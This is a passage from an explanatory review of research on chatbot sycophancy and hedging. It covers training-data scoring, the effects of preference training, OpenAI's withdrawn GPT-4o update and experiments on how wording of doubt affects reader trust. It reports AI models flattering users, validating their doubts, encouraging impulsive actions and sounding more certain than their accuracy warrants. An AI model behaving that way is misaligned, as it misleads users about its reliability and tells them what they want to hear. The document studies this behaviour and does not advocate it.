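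| Accepts framing, general advice | 94% | 90% | 81% | 82% | 63% |
| Validates, blamed posters | 20% | 74% | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Is indirect, blamed posters | 10% | 66% | 84% | 87% | 4% |

The base model accepts the user's framing more often than the finished model does, but validation and hedging are much rarer before instruction tuning.

The rows on indirectness are also evidence on whether base models hedge by default when they answer a question. Experiments on continuing novels or news articles could not test this. The three base models gave indirect answers to 37% to 59% of general requests for advice, two to three times as often as people did. After instruction tuning, the range rose to 87% to 90%. So some of the hedging seems to exist before chat training, but a large part of it appears only afterward.

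The base figures are uncertain because they cover only the 15% to 48% of replies that GPT-4o-mini rated coherent and relevant. GPT-4o-mini may have favoured replies that resembled a chatbot's. Without this filter, the range for indirectness falls to 20% to 35%, not far above the human rate. Some of the early hedging may also come from chatbots, since OLMo 3's training data before instruction tuning included chatbot answers written as plain text.

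The averages understate how much preference training affects hedging, because the one for self-image leaves out indirectness towards blamed posters. Preference training raised this indirectness from 66% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3, though it lowered it slightly in SmolLM3. Even if all seven of ELEPHANT's measures from these tests were included, OLMo 3's overall score would rise only from 83% to 84% with preference training, because the model became less likely to accept users' framing.

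### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data encourages sycophancy. For each of 450 opinion questions $p_i$, they recorded a model's activations $a$ when the answer agreed with the user ($c^+$) and when it disagreed ($c^-$). The average difference,

$$v = \frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\left[a(p_i, c^+) - a(p_i, c^-)\right],$$

is a "sycophancy direction" inside the model. They then ran samples of training text through the model and scored each text $x$ by how far its average activations $\bar{a}(x)$ lay along that direction,

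$$s(x) = (\bar{a}(x) - \mu)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average for all the training text they sampled. In an invented case with only two activations, suppose the direction, scaled to length 1, is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a text differs from the average by $(0.10, -0.05)$. Its score is $0.06 - 0.04 = 0.02$, slightly more sycophantic than average.

To test whether the direction affected sycophancy, the researchers pushed each finished model along it and had GPT-4.1 mini rate how sycophantic the replies were from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3.

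The next table gives the average scores. The last row covers the replies that voters preferred in Stanford Human Preferences, the dataset of Reddit votes.

| Text | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| Instruction data | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preference data | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Preferred Reddit replies | −0.114 | −0.155 | −0.142 |

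(The pretraining text for Tülu 3 is a stand-in, because Meta has not released Llama 3.1's corpus.)

Preferred Reddit replies score lower for flattery than the models' own instruction and preference data, and even than pretraining text. Web pages chosen by the DCLM filter, which learned partly from ELI5 answers, also score lower than pages chosen for educational value. Quiz questions that a language model wrote from Reddit threads score lowest of the 54 datasets used to train OLMo 3, although the model chose their wording.

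Part of the gap may only reflect the difference between human and chatbot writing. Comparing winning and losing Reddit replies avoids this problem, because people wrote both. The winning replies score 0.006 to 0.010 higher on sycophancy than the losing ones, and they have the higher score in about 52% of pairs. In the models' own preference data, the difference is 0.020 to 0.025. On this measure, Reddit's voters therefore lean very slightly towards sycophancy, and less than the raters and models that judged the chatbot answers.

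It isn't clear how much the score measures flattery. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of school maths problems about named people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tends to contain names and cheerful words like "glad". A typical text from the lowest-scoring instruction dataset for Tülu 3 includes the advice that straining batter "is not strictly necessary, but it can help". This hedged, balanced answer is in the chat tone, but it scores as unsycophantic.

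The researchers also point out that the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in instruction tuning as in preference training. But the number of examples is a poor measure of each stage's effect, because preference training can magnify small differences.

### The case for preference training

Before this work, most researchers blamed preference training for sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues made the best-known argument for this in 2023, using models that are now old. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, sycophancy was widespread in those chatbots, people often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, and reward models often scored them higher.

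Later evidence supports the second point. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in preference datasets. Among answers to requests for advice, 38% of preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% of preferred answers were indirect, compared with 54%. In a dataset that Anthropic built to make models helpful and harmless, 47% of preferred answers were indirect, compared with 41% of rejected ones. The differences are small, but they show that raters reward hedging as well as reassurance.

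In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off".

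The update combined several changes, including fresher data and the use of memory, so OpenAI could not attribute the flattery to the ratings alone. But OpenAI makes such updates through new chat training, and restoring the earlier version reversed the effect. Rewards late in training can evidently make a model much more sycophantic, whatever text it was pretrained on.

Experiments on users help explain why ratings would push a model this way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to resolve the conflict, but they trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic answers also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than a balanced answer would, which is another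 reason not to equate the chat tone with flattery.

Chat training can produce sycophancy without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had example replies rewritten in a warmer tone, with instructions to add reassurance, validation of feelings and the informal style of a trusted friend but keep every factual detail the same. Models trained on the rewritten replies became less accurate and more sycophantic. A change in tone was therefore enough, and the new tone was closer to a friend's conversation than to the impersonal manner of most chatbots.

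The findings on preference training and instruction tuning can be reconciled. Much of the instruction data for the three open models was written by stronger chatbots that had been through preference training themselves. Raters could have made the first chatbots flattering, and other models could then have learned to flatter by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test this, because the companies behind the stronger chatbots don't publish their training data. Their three models are also small, so larger ones may develop differently.

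### What forums can be blamed for

Forums are a plausible source of one sycophantic habit, accepting the way a question is framed. People accepted the user's framing in about 60% of answers to general requests for advice. Someone who asks a forum how to win back a former partner will usually get suggestions rather than a debate about whether to try. A base model could learn this habit from any text in which answers follow questions, including advice columns and manuals. Forums may supply much of that text, but nobody has compared this behaviour in base models trained with and without forum writing.

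Forums are a much less likely source of chat models' reassurance. Reddit's top comments offer little of it, and models acquire most of it at instruction tuning, from examples often written by other chatbots. Forum votes could strengthen it a little if developers used them in preference training, since the higher-voted replies are slightly more reassuring. But Reddit votes come mainly from bystanders, who lose nothing when someone tells the poster an unwelcome truth, while the thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer comes from the person whose feelings are at stake.

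## Whether the tone makes answers seem more authoritative

An answer can win a reader's trust just by sounding as if an expert wrote it. Critics disagree about whether chatbots sound like that. The Schneier on Security essay *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, about how chatbots may change human speech, warns that the "hyperconfident" tone of AI prose could make people's ordinary doubts feel like a failing. Others find chatbots too cautious, and they have some evidence. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), model-written texts scored lower on certainty than human-written ones, although they differed more on the other measures.

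Both complaints can be right, because they can refer to different things. Some hedges describe the world. "White vinegar may wear down rubber parts" means that vinegar damages some seals, and a writer can be completely sure of that. Other hedges describe the writer's confidence in the answer, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it's the seal". The chat model's reply about the washing machine contains four hedges, but the reader can't tell from it how likely the advice is to be wrong.

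A model can hedge in every sentence and always be right, or state a wrong answer without hedging. An answer misleads readers about its reliability when it sounds more or less certain than its accuracy justifies, however many hedges it contains.

### Plain answers and stated doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how often models express certainty or doubt about their answers. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine older GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models, all from 2023 or earlier. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers expressed either. When the prompts asked models to explain their reasoning or say how sure they were, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of those that expressed doubt.

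The researchers then asked 25 people to imagine playing a trivia game about capital cities with an AI helper. They saw only the opening of the helper's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after an expression of certainty, but only about 10% of the time after an expression of doubt. They also relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a plain opening, such as "The answer is".

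A chatbot therefore doesn't need to write "definitely" to sound certain. In the audit of Reddit Answers, GPT-5 used fewer certainty markers than the Reddit comments did, but readers may still have found its plain statements just as confident. Long answers could work differently from one-line replies, because hedges elsewhere in the text may also affect how sure an answer seems.

Preference training seems to be much of the reason the models tend not to express doubt. The base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the version with preference training expressed certainty more often. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way. In four preference datasets, expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.5% of the preferred texts and 5.0% of the rejected ones.

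A reward model trained on those datasets penalised doubt much more heavily. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03 and uncertain ones −1.86. By the usual formula for reward models, that gap means a plain reply would be preferred about 99.7% of the time.

The replies in this test were only openings, such as "I think it's". Doubt about a capital city is also a real weakness in an answer. The penalty for doubt may be smaller in full answers to harder questions.

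These results seem to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that raters slightly preferred indirect answers, especially since both teams used Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. But Cheng's team looked at whether advice was tactful or tentative, while Zhou's team searched for phrases that express doubt about an answer. Raters may like "you could try talking to her" and dislike "I'm not sure". If so, preference training would produce advice that sounds gentle and factual claims that sound certain. That would explain why critics can find the same chatbot both too hedged and too confident.

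Base models may have learned from forums some of the hedging that preference training later removed. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeats an earlier suggestion that models learned some of their habits of expressing confidence from forums, where questions tend to sound certain and answers often include hedges. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the base models' preference for uncertainty. If it is right, a chatbot's flat statement of a fact is less like a forum answer than what the base model would have written.

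### What readers can tell from an explanation

A model often has information about its own reliability that its answer doesn't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model internally assigned to its answer with readers' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States each judged answers to 40 questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are all old models now.

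The researchers grouped answers by confidence and measured how far the confidence in each group was from the share of correct answers:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m \rvert.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a reader gives each of 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. The reader gives each of another 10 answers a 50% chance, and half of them are right. The error is $0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.225$.

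Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations had a much higher calibration error than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better, and with GPT-3.5 their error was about 0.29, the same as everyone else's.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers who were used to more reliable chatbots would have overestimated the models' accuracy. The same level of trust would also be more justified in a newer model that is right more often.

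That objection is weaker against the other main result, on whether readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence ratings were higher for the right answer 59% to 60% of the time, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

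### Longer explanations and longer replies

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and the amount of explanation in the model's replies. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones had a median of 34. Other replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

Readers trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation, and more still when the explanation was long, even though the answer itself was the same. The explanations didn't help readers detect errors. Readers rated the right answer higher in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% of pairs with no explanation, which is not a meaningful difference.

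This is good evidence that explaining, one part of the chat tone, makes answers seem more authoritative. Readers may have responded to more than length, because longer explanations also give more reasons, and it is sensible to trust an answer more when it comes with reasons. But a model can also give reasons for a wrong answer, and these readers seldom knew enough to spot the flaws in them.

Length also complicates a direct comparison between chatbot answers and Reddit replies. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on Reddit's r/AskDocs in October 2022. The replies contained no ChatGPT text because ChatGPT had not yet been released. That December, the researchers put the same questions to the original ChatGPT. Three health professionals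 then compared each pair of replies without knowing which was which.

The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' replies. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's replies were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words compared with 52.

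One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician replied in three sentences that the person would probably be fine, should flush the eye and could call a poison hotline. ChatGPT expressed sympathy, described how to rinse the eye, listed symptoms that would need urgent care and said blindness was unlikely. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply.

Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained the result. ChatGPT's advantage fell to 71.4% against physician replies of above-median length and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. They concluded that ChatGPT did better even against the longest replies. But the longest quarter began at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168, so the check didn't compare replies of equal length. If it had, the physicians might have done as well as ChatGPT. Physicians who wrote more may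 also have taken more care, so length may not fully explain the narrower gap.

The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper, and they did not rate accuracy separately. Patients did not take part. The comparison suggests that professionals found an early chatbot's fuller replies better than brief forum replies. It does not suggest that the chat tone led anyone to trust bad advice.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

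To isolate the effect of tone, researchers need to change the wording without changing the information. Steyvers and colleagues did not fully manage this, because the reasons in the models' answers also changed with the level of confidence. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about a physics question, its answer included the argument that two carts stuck together might not be moving in the same direction.

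In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) varied how answers expressed doubt but kept the information the same. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the eight were right. For one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

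| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

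First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy, compared with answers that expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective matters, but the two kinds of doubt differed significantly from each other only in how willing people were to use the system, not in agreement or accuracy.

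Within the group that saw impersonal doubt, people agreed with 70.9% of the answers that began with it and 84.7% of the same system's other answers. For first-person doubt, the difference was smaller (73.4% against 79.5%) and not statistically significant. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, while "It's not clear" made them warier of the particular answer.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on step-by-step reasoning, in which the researchers swapped words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely" and checked that the length stayed the same. It summarizes earlier research as finding that hedging lowers trust, while a confident tone raises it even for wrong answers.

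### When one person's experience becomes a general claim

An impersonal explanation might also seem authoritative because readers can't tell where the claim came from. When a commenter writes "Mine stopped smelling in two days", readers know that the evidence is one washing machine, whereas "A hot empty cycle usually removes the smell" could come from one user, a repair manual or a laboratory test. The AI systems in the Reddit Answers audit used far fewer first-person words than the comments did, so their answers often leave out this kind of information.

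Some participants' comments in the experiment by Kim and colleagues fit this explanation. When asked why the system sometimes expressed doubt, 51.5% of those who saw impersonal doubt mentioned conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of those who saw first-person doubt. Only 7.4% blamed the system's limitations, compared with 20.7% in the first-person group. Impersonal wording thus seems to lead people to attribute doubt more to the subject and less to the system. Impersonal advice could similarly make one user's experience look like an established fact.

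Removing "I" doesn't always make a statement more convincing. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger in which personal hedges, such as "I feel like", were more persuasive than impersonal ones, such as "It feels like". A forum user who has fixed the same machine may also be more convincing than an anonymous paragraph. In the work on HUMT, people preferred the less human-like of two replies, but that doesn't show that they believed those replies more.

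None of these experiments turned a personal story into a general claim and then asked readers how much evidence supported it. The method in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) could be adapted for this. Participants compared two versions of a scientific finding, one written by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that sounded more confident. A study of forum comments would instead compare a user's own story with a chatbot's summary of it.

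### When a summary looks like a consensus

A balanced answer can also hide how many people hold each view. Suppose 19 forum users recommend vinegar and one warns that it ruins the seals. A chatbot that gives each view one clause makes a lopsided thread look evenly split. If it leaves out the warning, the thread looks unanimous. Readers of the thread can see the votes and objections and judge for themselves. The problem is worse if the summary draws on unrepresentative comments, as Reddit Answers does when it mostly quotes highly voted ones.

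AI summaries can influence opinion. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to the summary's position than those who saw none did.

The reported results cover people's opinions on the issues, not how many others they believed agreed, so we can't tell whether people mistook the summaries for a consensus. The summaries emphasised either benefits or harms, and their arguments may have persuaded readers directly. To test the consensus explanation, researchers would have to present the same views as a thread and as a summary, then ask readers how widely held they think each view is.

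Readers can also misjudge which side an answer takes. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable mismatch between the position an AI's answer took and the one participants thought it took. Balanced answers could make this more likely, because arguments for both sides give readers more room to see support for their own view. Those who do might feel that an impartial authority has confirmed their opinion, even if they don't believe that everyone shares it.

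### When hedges inform readers

Hedging and balance are useful when they match real uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues showed this in a longer version of their trivia game, where the AI helper sounded certain when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. Players got feedback after each of the 50 rounds and made the right choice 97% of the time.

When the helper gave five wrong answers with certainty in the first 20 rounds, players made the right choice only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though the helper's wording was reliable again by then. When it gave five right answers with doubt, they recovered to 98%. Overconfidence reduced trust more than needless caution did, at least in a game where players found out immediately whether they were right.

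Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, but matching the wording to the model's confidence can help without it. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings for explanations whose stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, readers' estimates were more accurate, and readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because the readers knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

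In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could look things up, and they were more accurate when the AI expressed doubt, even though it was no more likely to do so when it was wrong. Several said the doubt had prompted them to check the sources. But people who saw no AI answers still did best. The system was wrong half the time, so this result is weak evidence about more accurate chatbots.

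Models also lose some information when they put their internal confidence into words. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy best, followed by how often they repeated the same answer, then confidence stated in words, and finally confidence stated as a number. Instruction tuning made the internal probabilities less well calibrated but the stated confidence better calibrated. Chat training can therefore make a model's stated doubt more informative, even if preference training makes it rarer.

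Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest probability that each of 80 answers per language seemed to express. In English, the average range was 39% to 61%, so a single hedge can leave a lot of room for interpretation. Speakers of Italian and Hindi read more confidence into the least certain phrases than speakers of the other languages did.

People may also give hedges less weight when they see them often. Rathi and colleagues had bilingual participants play a similar trivia game in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, and the researchers suggest that readers therefore discount it. If they are right, users of a chatbot that adds "may" and "might" to every answer could learn to ignore those words, even when an answer is uncertain.

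The effect of a warning also depends on whether it applies to single words or to the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), cues that marked individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them find its errors. Cues about the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. The study tested uncertainty displays, not ordinary hedges, but readers could react to scattered hedges in the same way, taking them as a sign of care and trusting the rest of the answer more.

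*U-Lens* (2026) points out that hedges can help readers notice the doubtful parts of a long response, but readers still have to work out which parts matter and what to check. In the washing machine answer, "may wear down rubber parts" and "might be the cause" look equally tentative, although one is a warning about vinegar and the other is a guess about the hose.
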